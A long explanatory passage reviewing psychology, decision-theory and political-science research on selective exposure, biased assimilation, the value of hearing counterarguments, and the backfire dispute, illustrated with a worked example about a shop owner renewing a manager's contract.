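# Whether counterarguments improve decisions when people read selectively

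## Selective reading, counterarguments and what counts as a better decision

People making a decision tend to read material that agrees with what they already think. Psychologists call this selective exposure and have run experiments on it since the 1950s. The obvious remedy is the counterargument, a reason or piece of evidence against the view or option a person currently favours. Whether counterarguments work depends a good deal on the goal, because a counterargument can change a belief, make someone's reading less one-sided, or lead to a more accurate decision without doing the other two.

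A shop owner might have to decide by Friday whether to renew her manager's contract. She leans towards renewal. So far she has read the sales figures, which are good, and two letters from happy customers. She has not yet read a folder of exit interviews in which three former employees blame the manager for their leaving. Psychologists have given volunteers a task much like this one.

That folder can fail to help her at four steps. She may never find it, because her deputy forwards only good news. She may see it among the attachments and read something else. She may read it but dismiss it because she thinks people who quit always blame the boss. Or she may take it seriously, feel less sure than before, and still decide to renew, which could be the right decision. Emailing her the folder addresses only the first of these problems.

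People can read a narrow range of news even when their apps offer a varied one. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommenders, compared what the apps showed people with what those people clicked. Entropy, a measure of variety that rises as items spread more evenly over categories, was 0.835 for the items shown and 0.540 for the items clicked. A gap remained after the auditors adjusted for people clicking on fewer items than they see. The audit sorted news by category and not by which side it took, so it does not test selective exposure.

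### Three terms that people mix up

Selective exposure means choosing to read or hear material that agrees with what one already thinks. Biased assimilation occurs later, when someone who has read both sides weighs the evidence and judges it more favourably if it supports their view. The classic source on biased assimilation is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), a study of people with strong opinions on capital punishment.

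Confirmation bias is the umbrella term for the tendency to seek, weigh and remember evidence in favour of a view already held. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, adds that the selectivity is usually unwitting, unlike that of a defence lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose. The term also covers behaviour that has little to do with reading. In a well-known puzzle, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to find the rule behind them. Many guess "successive even numbers", test only triplets that fit the guess, hear "yes" every time, and never learn that the rule was "increasing numbers". They have no stake in the answer, so a demonstration of confirmation bias in general isn't evidence that people avoid the other side's articles.

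In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) separately measured which arguments students chose to read and how they rated arguments, within one session. Students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments about gun control or affirmative action, each labelled with the organisation it came from. Later, they rated the strength of four arguments for and four against on the other issue. Although they were told to be even-handed throughout, they tended to open arguments from their own side and to rate arguments they agreed with as stronger. The bias in the ratings was clearest among students who felt strongly and knew a lot about politics.

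People can weigh arguments badly even when they read them carefully. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, used the time to look for refutations, and judged those arguments weaker. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, a 2025 brain-recording experiment, found a similar bias in simple perception. After people had committed to a judgement, their brains still registered contrary evidence with no detectable loss of precision, but their later judgements made less use of it. If the same holds for arguments, presenting counterarguments more clearly won't do much to improve how people weigh them.

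### How strong selective exposure is

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues produced the standard estimate in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009) by pooling 67 reports containing 91 studies, 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 people. In the typical study, a participant states an opinion or makes a decision, then chooses articles to read from a list of titles, half supporting that position and half opposing it.

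The average preference for agreeing material was d = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39), or about a third of a standard deviation, which measures how much people typically differ from one another. This is equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.92. If 100 people each had to choose one of two articles, roughly 66 would choose the one that agreed with them and 34 would choose the other, so the preference is real but far from a complete refusal to read opposing views.

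Results also vary a lot around the average. The comparisons below come only from studies that varied the condition in question, so they are more reliable than comparisons across unrelated experiments, but several use as few as six groups on each side.

| What varied | Weaker preference for agreeing material | Stronger preference |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agreeing material on offer | low: −0.01 | high: 0.55 |
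| Commitment to the view | low: 0.15 | high: 0.43 |
| Link between the issue and personal values | low: 0.33 | high: 0.80 |
| Closed-mindedness | low: 0.11 | high: 0.69 |
| Confidence in the view | high: 0.19 | low: 0.53 |
| Which side's material was more useful for the task | opposing: −0.39 | agreeing: 0.54 |

The row on confidence may surprise readers. Hart and colleagues suggest that people who expect to be able to answer a challenge find it less threatening and so have less reason to avoid it. The row on quality is hard to interpret because experimenters nearly always raised or lowered the quality of both sides together (the two correlate at 0.96), so nobody can tell from these data whether an expert counterargument attracts readers or deters them.

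Surprisingly, people with a stake in the outcome, such as a prize for a correct choice, searched about as one-sidedly as people without one.

The last row matters most here. When opposing material served a current goal better than agreeing material did, people preferred the opposing material, by about as much as they usually prefer agreeing material. But in one of the standard set-ups, participants expected to take part in a debate and read the counterarguments so that they could rebut them. The result doesn't imply that they were more willing to change their minds.

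The meta-analysis offers some reassurance that counterarguments do not strengthen readers' preference for material they agree with. Across the 24 groups whose views were challenged before they chose what to read, that preference was 0.27, no stronger than the 0.38 among people whose views had been neither challenged nor supported. By contrast, a 1981 experiment had found that people searched more one-sidedly after reading opposing material.

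It is less clear how widely these results generalize. University students made up 84% of the groups and high school students another 12%, and the median study dates from 1981. The 13 groups that were not just students showed a larger bias, at 0.66. Some individual findings in this literature have also failed to replicate at least once. One influential experiment reported that the bias depends on how many articles are available, and FORRT's *Selective exposure and information quantity* lists one successful replication and one failure. For a related claim, that people are more selective when their self-control is depleted, FORRT's *Self-regulation and selective exposure* lists a single failed replication.

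Newer work has mostly added detail to the 2009 estimate. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, still rely on it for the general effect. Their two experiments offered people texts that portrayed migrants positively, some written as stories and some as plain exposition. When the experiments were pooled (1,571 participants), people with more negative attitudes towards refugees tended to prefer the exposition, though only one experiment showed this on its own.

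*Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* (Mangold, Schoch and Stier, 2024) gives the best recent figures on behaviour outside the laboratory. It covers the web browsing of more than 7,000 people in six democracies over three months of 2019, and scores how far liberals and conservatives visited different news sites, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for complete separation. The scores for non-political news were low in every country. They were higher for political articles on which people stayed two minutes or more, and in the United States they approached 0.3, a level that researchers on segregation treat as a sign of enclaves. These scores don't convert into d, and the tracking missed phones, but the rise with longer visits fits the idea that people land on all sorts of pages and stay on the ones they like. In every country, at least half the participants never spent two minutes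 on any political article, so counterarguments in the news were unlikely to reach them.

### Before and after the choice

The shop owner has not decided yet, and this may matter more than her personality. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013) asked people to consider buying products such as a camera, a hotel stay or a laptop. Participants moved an unmarked slider to show which way they were leaning, chose reviews to read, and then decided. Before the decision, their leaning had no detectable effect on which reviews they picked. In the third experiment, positive reviews made up 38% of the picks by people leaning towards buying and 36% of the picks by people leaning against (odds ratio 1.08). After the decision, the figures were 57% and 30% (odds ratio 3.09).

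When asked about their search strategy, most participants described a balanced one, and on average they rated searching for confirming reviews as undesirable. They seem to have known that one-sided reading could lead to a worse choice if they hadn't yet decided. But they still weighed the reviews one-sidedly, rating them as more favourable to the option they leaned towards. They did this both before and after deciding, with no reliable difference between the two.

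Other experiments have found selective exposure before the final choice. Chaxel and colleagues point out that several of these first asked people to state a "preliminary decision", and they suspect that stating it already gives people a position to defend. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the purchases in their own work were hypothetical, so their results might not apply to a real contract with a manager one likes. Still, if they are right, it would be better to give the shop owner the folder before she tells anyone what she is going to do.

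Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022), in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, studied how people look at evidence after making a choice, using a task that involved neither politics nor pride. Participants glanced at two patches of dots, said which held more, and rated their confidence. They then had four seconds to look again, one patch at a time, before a second choice. They looked longer at the patch they had picked, especially when they felt confident. Equal viewing would have made sense, since the answer depended on the difference between the patches. The more lopsided their viewing, the less likely they were to change their minds, even when they had been wrong. When the experimenters controlled the viewing times in a follow-up, lopsided viewing no longer predicted sticking with the first answer.

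The second choices were still more accurate than the first because people got more evidence, even though they searched for it in a biased way. Recording only the balance of viewing would have missed this improvement.

### What researchers measure

Most experiments on counterarguments record attitude change by asking participants to place themselves on a scale before and after reading. This measure is easy to collect but less straightforward than it sounds. Taber and Lodge criticize the capital punishment study for asking people whether their views had become more extreme instead of comparing two measurements. They also object that someone who starts at the end of a scale has no room to move further out. Both points bear on claims of backfire, where a person moves further towards their original view after reading a counterargument.

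Studies of reading measure how much people read from each side by counting articles or timing visits. Timing is unreliable because people spend longer on arguments they are trying to refute. Another method tests whether people will accept a smaller possible prize to avoid opposing arguments. In *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time* (2022), participants could read eight arguments against their own position on aid for refugees and enter a draw for 10 euros, or read eight that agreed with them and enter a draw for 7 euros.

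Accuracy can be measured only when there is a known answer, as with the dots. Gun control has no known answer, so the political experiments reveal little about accuracy. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the share of answers that turn out right, and one-sided thinking tends to go with higher confidence. Nickerson describes a mock trial in which jurors who used the evidence selectively were more confident in their verdicts than jurors who tried to weigh both sides. *Symmetrical choices and biased confidence during uncertain personality trait judgments* (2024) reviews earlier work suggesting that people use evidence for and against an option when they choose, but largely ignore the evidence against it when they judge how confident they are.

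The last category is real choices that have consequences for the chooser, such as a vote, a treatment or an investment. These are the rarest in the laboratory literature. Because a real choice can still be a bad one, it also has to be judged on decision quality, which means how good the choice is by a standard outside the chooser, such as a known right answer or a later return.

*A New Look at Selective-Exposure Effects*, a 2010 review by Fischer and Greitemeyer, states that selective exposure harms the quality of decision outcomes. That is probably often true, but it doesn't follow that someone whose attitude has shifted or softened after reading a counterargument will decide better.

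Suppose the shop owner's prior, the probability she gives a claim before seeing new evidence, is 90% that the manager is good, and she will renew at anything above 50%. If good and bad managers collect angry exit interviews equally often, her folder of them is no evidence either way, and she should stay at 90%, though she would look stubborn on an attitude scale. Now suppose that 60% of bad managers collect such complaints and only 20% of good ones do. If she updates correctly, her odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%, and she still renews. An owner who started at 55% would drop below 30% on the same evidence and let the manager go.

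Moderation has the same weakness. If 100 owners are each 90% sure their manager will do well, and 90 of the managers do, the owners are well calibrated. A vivid but uninformative counterargument that pulls them all down to 60% makes them more moderate but less accurate. Becoming more extreme doesn't prove error either. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that two groups can read the same mixed evidence without bias and end up further apart. Some modellers even defend confirmation bias. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024), simulated learners who gave somewhat more weight to confirming results made better choices as a group.

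## What theory predicts about hearing the other side

Decision theorists have proved that a rational person should never turn down free evidence before making a choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1967.

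Good's reasoner gives every possibility a probability, updates by Bayes' rule, and picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose the shop owner can open the folder of exit interviews before she decides about her manager. She could always open it, ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so opening it can't lower her expected result. If some possible contents would change her choice, she expects to do better, because she would switch only when the other choice looked better. In symbols, with E for what the folder might contain, a for an act and EU for expected utility:

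Σ P(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(a | E)

On the left she picks the best act for each possible content, whereas on the right she has to pick a single act for all of them.

The expectations in this result are calculated from her own prior. She may still be unlucky and open the folder at a misleading interview. If her prior is badly wrong, the proof doesn't guarantee anything about how often she will actually be right.

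Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked a related question about when one source of information is better than another for everybody. He started from a definition by the mathematicians Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source is more informative than another if, in any decision, a person could achieve with the first whatever she could achieve with the second. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, this is equivalent to being able to produce the second source's reports by adding noise to the first's. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the result to sources with any number of possible reports. Two sources together are always at least as informative as either alone, since a listener can ignore one of them. But Blackwell's test often can't rank two sources with opposite slants, and then the better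 one depends on the listener's prior and on what is at stake.

### Assumptions that real readers break

Good's proof needs several conditions, and most of them fail for someone reading the news or preparing a decision at work.

- The evidence costs nothing. Reading takes time, and Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abiities vs. the World’s Problems*, argues that more search is worthwhile only while its expected benefit exceeds its cost. An owner who would renew the contract whatever the folder contained has no practical reason to read it.
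- The reader updates correctly and is certain that she will.
- She knows how the evidence reached her. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that free evidence can be worth refusing when the inquiry behind it is biased, even for someone who updates by the book.
- Reading changes her beliefs and nothing else. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would spoil the novel by first finding out who the villain is. The guarantee also fails in strategic settings, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes. A manager who hears that the owner is reading complaints may start looking for another job.
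- She has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what she knows. Real people haven't, so a counterargument can help them even if it contains no new fact. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) calls this the value of conversation: the listener gains a better way of working things out.
- The person who learns is the person who decides whether to learn. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, mentions a 1974 note in which Good pointed out that the argument fails when one person decides whether somebody else should get more information.

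The last condition matters a lot for policy because editors, employers and platforms that show people counterarguments are deciding on someone else's behalf. They may reasonably expect some readers to draw the wrong conclusion, so Good's theorem doesn't imply that they should show the counterarguments.

Neth challenges the second condition. In his example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large bet wins $2 or loses $10. If the first toss lands heads, she should put the chance of heads on the second at two thirds, which justifies the small bet (an expected gain of 33 cents) but not the large one (an expected loss of $2). But if she thinks there is more than a one in seven chance that seeing the first toss would make her overconfident and lead her to take the large bet, she is better off not looking.

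The argument depends only on Ann's doubt that she will update correctly, and she may in fact update perfectly every time. But the threshold is low because the large bet has such a large downside. Someone who can only overreact mildly, or who can reverse the decision later, has much less reason to stay ignorant.

### A worked example

Even a perfect reasoner who has time for only one source can do better by listening to her own side. Suppose a shop owner thinks there is a 70% chance that her manager is good and a 30% chance that the manager is bad. She considers losing a good manager as serious a mistake as keeping a bad one.

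Her deputy, the agreeing source, likes the manager. He always reports A when A is true, but when B is true, he reports B half the time and A the other half. A former employee, the opposing source, dislikes the manager. She always reports B when B is true, but when A is true, she reports A half the time and B the other half.

| Who the owner hears | Her best guess | Right guesses in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
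| Nobody | A | 70 |
| Agreeing source | whatever the source reports | 85 |
| Opposing source | A, whatever the source reports | 70 |
| Both | B only if the agreeing source reports B | 85 |

In 100 such cases, 70 managers are good and 30 are bad. The deputy criticises 15 of the bad managers (by reporting B) and none of the good ones. The owner can therefore be certain that any manager he criticises is bad, and she avoids 15 mistakes.

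The former employee reports A for 35 of the good managers, but the owner would have kept those anyway. She reports B for the other 35 good managers and for all 30 bad ones. When she reports B, A is therefore still slightly more likely, at 35 to 30, or 54%. Nothing she says should change the owner's decision, and an owner who always followed her reports would be right only 65 times out of 100. Hearing her in addition to the deputy doesn't help either. They disagree in 50 cases, and 35 of those involve good managers, so the chance that the manager is good is again 70% and the owner still renews.

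The opposing source becomes useful if she is more reliable. If she correctly reports A in a share q of the cases where A is true, an owner who follows her is right 30 + 70q times in 100. Following her beats having no source once q passes 57%, and beats following the agreeing source once q passes about 79%. She needs to be more reliable than the deputy because she makes her mistakes about good managers, who are more common. Getting 21% of the 70 good managers wrong produces about 15 mistakes, as does getting 50% of the other 30 wrong.

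The result also depends on the stakes. Suppose keeping a bad manager costs three times as much as losing a good one, so the owner should renew only if she is more than 75% sure the manager is good. Counting each good manager lost as one unit, the average cost per 100 cases is 70 with no source, 45 with the deputy and 35 with the former employee. The former employee, the opposing source, is now the better one, and adding the deputy gains nothing. With no information the owner would now let the manager go, and the former employee is biased in that direction. When two sources are equally reliable, the one biased towards what the listener would do anyway is more useful, because she can trust a report that goes against that bias.

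So selective exposure isn't proof of bad reasoning, and correcting it will not always improve decisions. But this defence of one-sided reading applies only to people who have to choose which side to hear. If they can hear both without extra effort or expense, and understand each side's bias, they lose nothing by doing so. The owner also learns something about her risk from the former employee's view, even when it doesn't change her choice. With the deputy's praise alone, she is 82% sure of the manager in 85 cases. With both reports, she is certain in 35 of those cases and only 70% sure in the other 50, where she might offer a shorter contract.

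### Whether people pick the better source

In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) had 344 people guess whether a ball drawn from an urn was orange or green. The mix of balls gave one colour a 70%, 75% or 80% chance of being drawn. Before guessing, participants chose one of two computerised advisers, knowing exactly how often each adviser would give each report. A correct guess in a randomly selected round earned $10.

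In six rounds the advisers sometimes gave false reports in favour of one colour, as in the shop example, and the agreeing adviser was the better choice. The opposing adviser was better in six other rounds, where advisers could stay silent but never said anything false. With a prior of 70%, the opposing adviser revealed the unlikely colour 70% of the time when it was true, so silence from that adviser was evidence for the likely colour. Participants who guessed the likely colour whenever the opposing adviser was silent would be wrong 9 times in 100, compared with 21 times in 100 with the agreeing adviser.

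This distinction has practical weight. Hearing the other side is a better bet when partisans leave things out than when they make things up.

Participants chose the worse adviser 36% of the time when advisers could give false reports and 48% of the time when they could stay silent. In two control rounds where one adviser was plainly better, they chose wrongly only 11% of the time, so they had understood the task. Allowing for two slips in twelve choices, the researchers could match 70% of participants to a fixed rule. Of these, 35% chose optimally, 35% always chose the agreeing adviser, and 17% always chose the opposing one.

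People who chose the better adviser improved on their prior about seven times as much as people who chose the worse one. Part of that gap could reflect differences between the people who chose each adviser, so the researchers also assigned advisers in half the sessions. By their estimate, people who always chose the agreeing adviser captured 41% of the possible improvement and would have captured 77% with the better adviser. The rest of their shortfall came from using the advisers' reports badly.

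Participants had no reason to care whether a ball was orange, so a wish to protect a belief can't explain these choices. They tended to know which rule they were following and to think it was a good one. Apparently, people can search one-sidedly because they are honestly mistaken about which information is useful.

Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, ran a similar experiment online with 201 Americans, using the type of source in the shop example. Participants guessed whether a ball was blue or red over five rounds, with blue always more likely. They could consult a "blue expert" or a "red expert". Informed experts told the truth, and uninformed ones named their favourite colour. The experimenters varied how likely blue was and the share of experts who were informed.

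| Prior for blue | Informed experts, agreeing / opposing | Better source | Chose the worse source | Accuracy gained over the prior (points) | Gain available (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% / 50% | agreeing | 34% | 6.7 | 16.9 |
| 80% | 50% / 50% | agreeing | 30% | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| 60% | 30% / 70% | opposing | 24% | 14.8 | 28.4 |
| 80% | 30% / 70% | agreeing | 76% | −3.4 | 7.7 |

People seem to have consulted whichever expert was more reliable and given little thought to the prior. In the last row, the opposing expert was more reliable, but the prior was so strong that a rational listener would have ignored his red reports. Most participants consulted him anyway. Montanari and Nunnari conclude that these people guessed worse than if they had followed the prior, but the loss of 3.4 points has a standard error of 3.9, so it could be due to chance. It is clearer that they failed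 to collect the available gain.

Participants also gave too little weight to contrary reports from their own side and too much to those from the other side. A blue expert would say "red" only if he knew the ball was red, so such a report was conclusive. Participants followed it 83% of the time, and depending on the condition they still gave blue an average probability of between 14% and 31%, when the correct figure was zero. The red expert was likely to say "red" in any case, so his saying it should not have changed their guess when the prior was 80%, but they followed it 62% of the time. These figures come from people who had chosen their own expert, which may have affected the results.

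### Evidence that someone has selected

People in both experiments knew how each source slanted its reports. In real life people often don't know this, which makes one-sided reading more dangerous than the shop example suggests.

Suppose each customer letter is favourable with probability 60% if the manager is good and 40% if the manager is bad. The deputy has ten letters and forwards three favourable ones to the owner. If she treats them as a random sample, each letter multiplies her odds that the manager is good by 1.5, and her probability rises from 70% to 89%. But the deputy could have found at least three favourable letters among ten 99% of the time with a good manager and 83% of the time with a bad one. If she allows for this, her probability should rise only to 73%. Ignoring the letters she didn't see therefore makes her overconfident, even though all the letters are genuine.

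Charness and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and by Jin and co-workers in which many people neglected missing information or were not suspicious enough when others failed to disclose something. Counterarguments are especially useful to people who make this mistake. If the former employee now forwards three unfavourable letters from the same ten, the naive owner's estimate returns to the original 70%. That is also the correct answer, because finding at least three letters of each kind is equally likely with a good manager and a bad one.

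Giving both sides equal space corrects overconfidence when the evidence is fairly even, but creates underconfidence when it strongly favours one side. If eight of the ten letters were favourable, someone who read all of them would be 96% sure that the manager was good. A naive owner who saw two favourable and two unfavourable letters would stay at 70%.

### How two reasonable readers can move apart

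If two people agree on how likely a piece of evidence is when a claim is true and when it is false, the evidence must shift their belief in the claim in the same direction, however different their priors. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that bears on the evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) used small probabilistic models to work out when this can happen in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*.

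Suppose the former employees complain that the manager is strict. The owner is 80% sure that the shop needs a strict manager, because stock has been disappearing, while her deputy puts the probability at 20%. They agree on everything else. If the shop needs strictness, good managers attract such complaints 60% of the time and bad ones 30%. If it doesn't, the figures are reversed. When both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the complaints raise the owner's probability that the manager is good from 70% to 78%. The same complaints would lower the deputy's probability to 31% if he had started at 40%.

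Benoît and Dubra call evidence like this equivocal. They add that the same past experience often shapes both a person's main opinion and the background belief, which is why the opinions of whole groups can move further apart. This explanation could account for some of the polarization that psychologists have attributed to bias. It doesn't show that readers in those studies reasoned this way, and someone can always invent a background belief that fits the results afterward. A fair test would measure background beliefs before anyone reads the evidence.

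Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, offers a different defence. People examine unwelcome studies harder than welcome ones, as Edwards and Smith found with arguments, and sometimes they discover real flaws. Those flaws are evidence too, so two people who began with the same studies can end up with different evidence, and each may be judging it sensibly. But this justifies their final judgements better than it justifies the search that led to them. Someone who has checked only one side for flaws should expect the other side to have some she hasn't found, and so should be less confident.

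These models show that backfire needn't be irrational, which is different from showing that it is common.

### When uneven weighing helps a group

*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* simulated a much simpler task than judging arguments. Simulated learners repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which paid out more often, and each learner saw what every other learner chose and won. Biased learners adjusted their estimates three times as much after results that supported their latest choice as after results that went against it.

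This bias helped in most conditions because it widened the gap between the learners' estimates for the two levers, so random noise was less likely to make them pick the worse one. It tended to hurt very small groups when both levers paid out often. With levers that paid out 90% and 70% of the time, learners in groups of five ended up choosing the better lever 95% of the time if they had the threefold bias and 84% if they had none. Pairs with a ninefold bias ended up choosing it 69% of the time, compared with 85% for unbiased pairs. Often one partner in these biased pairs settled on the better lever and the other did not. Larger groups could tolerate more bias because somebody was usually trying the other lever.

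The learners in this model saw every result, including those from options they had rejected, but gave some results less weight. The simulation therefore does not support selective exposure, and the benefits it showed depend on everyone continuing to see what happens to people who choose differently.

### Arguments that the listener cannot judge

John Stuart Mill gave the classic case for hearing opponents in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct it, and that they need to hear criticism to do so. He also thought it important to hear arguments from people who believe them, since a teacher who summarises the other side will rarely put its case at full strength. Baron quotes Mill as an early advocate of what psychologists now call actively open-minded thinking. Baron adds that people may hold opinions they have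 never examined, since nobody can study everything, but should hold them with low confidence.

Mill's argument depends on listeners usually being able to tell good criticism from bad. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubts that they can in the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. Alexander describes being convinced by unorthodox books about ancient history, then by the rebuttals, and then by the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander concludes that people who can't tell true arguments from false ones in a field should stop letting those arguments persuade them and go with the experts.

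Bayes' rule supports part of this. If false claims in some field come with persuasive arguments as often as true ones do, persuasiveness is not evidence, and the listener should keep her prior after hearing them. She has reason to refuse to listen only if she also fears being persuaded anyway, as Ann feared the large bet. The policy protects a bad prior as much as a good one, so it works only if she has picked the right experts. It suits ancient history better than the shop, where the owner can check a complaint by looking at the rota.

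The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), arguing that people can know something so well that they should remain unmoved by an argument against it, even if every step seems right and they can't find the flaw. Most people can't say exactly what is wrong with Zeno's proof that nothing moves, but they are right to go on believing in motion. However, people who are wrong often feel that they know, too, so a rule of dismissing arguments against what one knows will improve decisions only as far as one's sense of knowing is accurate. The rule is reasonable for arithmetic but poor for judging a manager after reading the sales figures and two letters.

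C. Thi Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, raises a problem that Mill's remedy doesn't address. In an epistemic bubble, people haven't come across the other side, and hearing it may be enough to help. In an echo chamber, they have learned to distrust outsiders, so more exposure may achieve nothing or make matters worse. Suppose the deputy has warned the owner that former staff will attack the manager out of spite. If she believes they would complain whatever the truth was, she learns nothing about the manager from their complaints. The deputy also looks more reliable to her, because he predicted them.

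Sending her more exit interviews will not solve this. She might take the same criticism seriously if it came from her accountant, whom she trusts and who has no quarrel with the manager, or from the deputy himself. Her distrust might also be justified, since some former employees complain out of spite. She could find out by checking whether people who left under earlier managers complained just as much.

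## Experiments that assign people opposing arguments

The most direct way to learn how a counterargument affects readers is to make sure everyone reads it. In the experiments below, researchers chose the material, gave it to every participant in a group, and asked about their beliefs afterwards. If participants' views stayed the same or hardened, the cause must be how they handled the opposing argument, since they could not avoid it.

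### The capital punishment study

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class and picked 48 who held strong and consistent opinions on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a student who preferred one method would not automatically prefer one conclusion.

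Each student first read a card that gave only the result of one study, then rated how far it had changtheir views on a scale from −8 to 8. A second card described the study's method, along with criticisms and replies. The student rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining the ratings, and again rated how far their views had changed. The student then repeated these steps with the other study.

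Students rated the study that agreed with their view more highly, a pattern called biased assimilation. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents rated both negatively, giving the pro-deterrence study −2.1 and the other −0.3.

After reading only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty said they had moved towards the evidence. When the result showed deterrence, supporters reported moving 1.3 points towards the death penalty and opponents 0.4. When it showed the opposite, they reported moving 0.7 and 0.9 points away from it. The two sides diverged only after reading the details and criticisms. Supporters then said that each study had left them more in favour, including the one that found no deterrence, and opponents said that each had left them more against. Over both studies, supporters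 reported moving 1.5 points towards the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points away from it. Apparently, people used the discussion of flaws to support the view they already held.

### Two objections to it

The students were judging how much their own views had changed, which people may not be able to do. Someone who has just written an essay on why a study is worthless could sincerely say that it strengthened her view, yet tick the same box she would have ticked a week earlier. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found polarization on capital punishment in people's self-reported changes. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who started out neutral and formed an opinion. They called the move from moderate to extreme "a real but infrequent outcome"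 of reading mixed evidence.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, report that no replication that measured views before and after has found polarization. They consider it a more serious problem that all 48 students in the original study read the same mixture of evidence, which left no comparison group for judging the evidence's effect.

In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people online to show that the design was at fault and not the data.

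| | Supporters, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating, pro-deterrence study minus the other | 3.1 | 3.2 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Convincingness, pro-deterrence study minus the other | 3.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty | 1.5 | 2.6 | −1.7 | −3.1 |

The old results appeared again, and the self-reported changes were even larger, perhaps because people answered with online sliders. But these 118 people were one of six randomly assigned groups in a larger experiment, which had 686 participants according to the corrected count in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. The other groups read two pro-deterrence reports, two anti-deterrence reports, two inconclusive reports, or one inconclusive report with one pro- or anti-deterrence report.

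With that comparison, the polarization disappeared. Reading two pro-deterrence reports instead of two anti-deterrence ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike. The closest test of the 1979 claim compares people who read one report on each side with people who read two inconclusive ones. Guess and Coppock estimated that the first group believed in deterrence about 0.3 points more. The difference was about the same among supporters and opponents, though it was statistically significant only among opponents. If mixed evidence drove people apart, it should have raised belief among supporters and lowered it among opponents.

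The evidence for biased assimilation is solid, but it doesn't imply that people's views grow further apart. A reader can give an unwelcome study a lower quality rating, report that it only confirmed what she thought, and still end up somewhat closer to its conclusion than if she hadn't read it.

### The backfire dispute

While psychologists argued about mixed evidence, political scientists began testing plain corrections of false claims. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock news articles containing a misleading statement by a politician. Some copies also included a correction. The students then said how much they agreed with the false claim.

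In the first experiment, in autumn 2005, 130 participants read an article that quoted President Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some also saw a correction citing an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction believed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 64% of those who saw one. Among everyone else, the figures were 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

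The experiment included only 33 conservatives. If about half of them read each version, the jump amounts to about five students. The statement they rated also combined two claims, that Iraq had the weapons and that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A reader who already suspects that he hid them will not be surprised that nobody found any. That finding is close to the equivocal evidence that theorists use to explain how reasonable people's opinions can diverge.

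In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran three more experiments with 197 students. This time, with a simpler article and a simpler question, the correction about Iraq worked on conservatives. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired, and agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67% among 60 students on the right. The last correction explained that Bush had limited federal funding for stem cell research but had not banned the research. It reduced belief in a ban among centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals. Attributing the articles to Fox News or to the *New York Times* made no detectable difference.

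Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue hard against an unwelcome fact end up with more reasons for their view in mind than they started with. To find conservatives who still resisted the correction about Iraq, they looked at students who called Iraq the country's most important problem. The correction failed among those on the right, but there were only eight of them, and Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that this analysis pushes their data to the limit.

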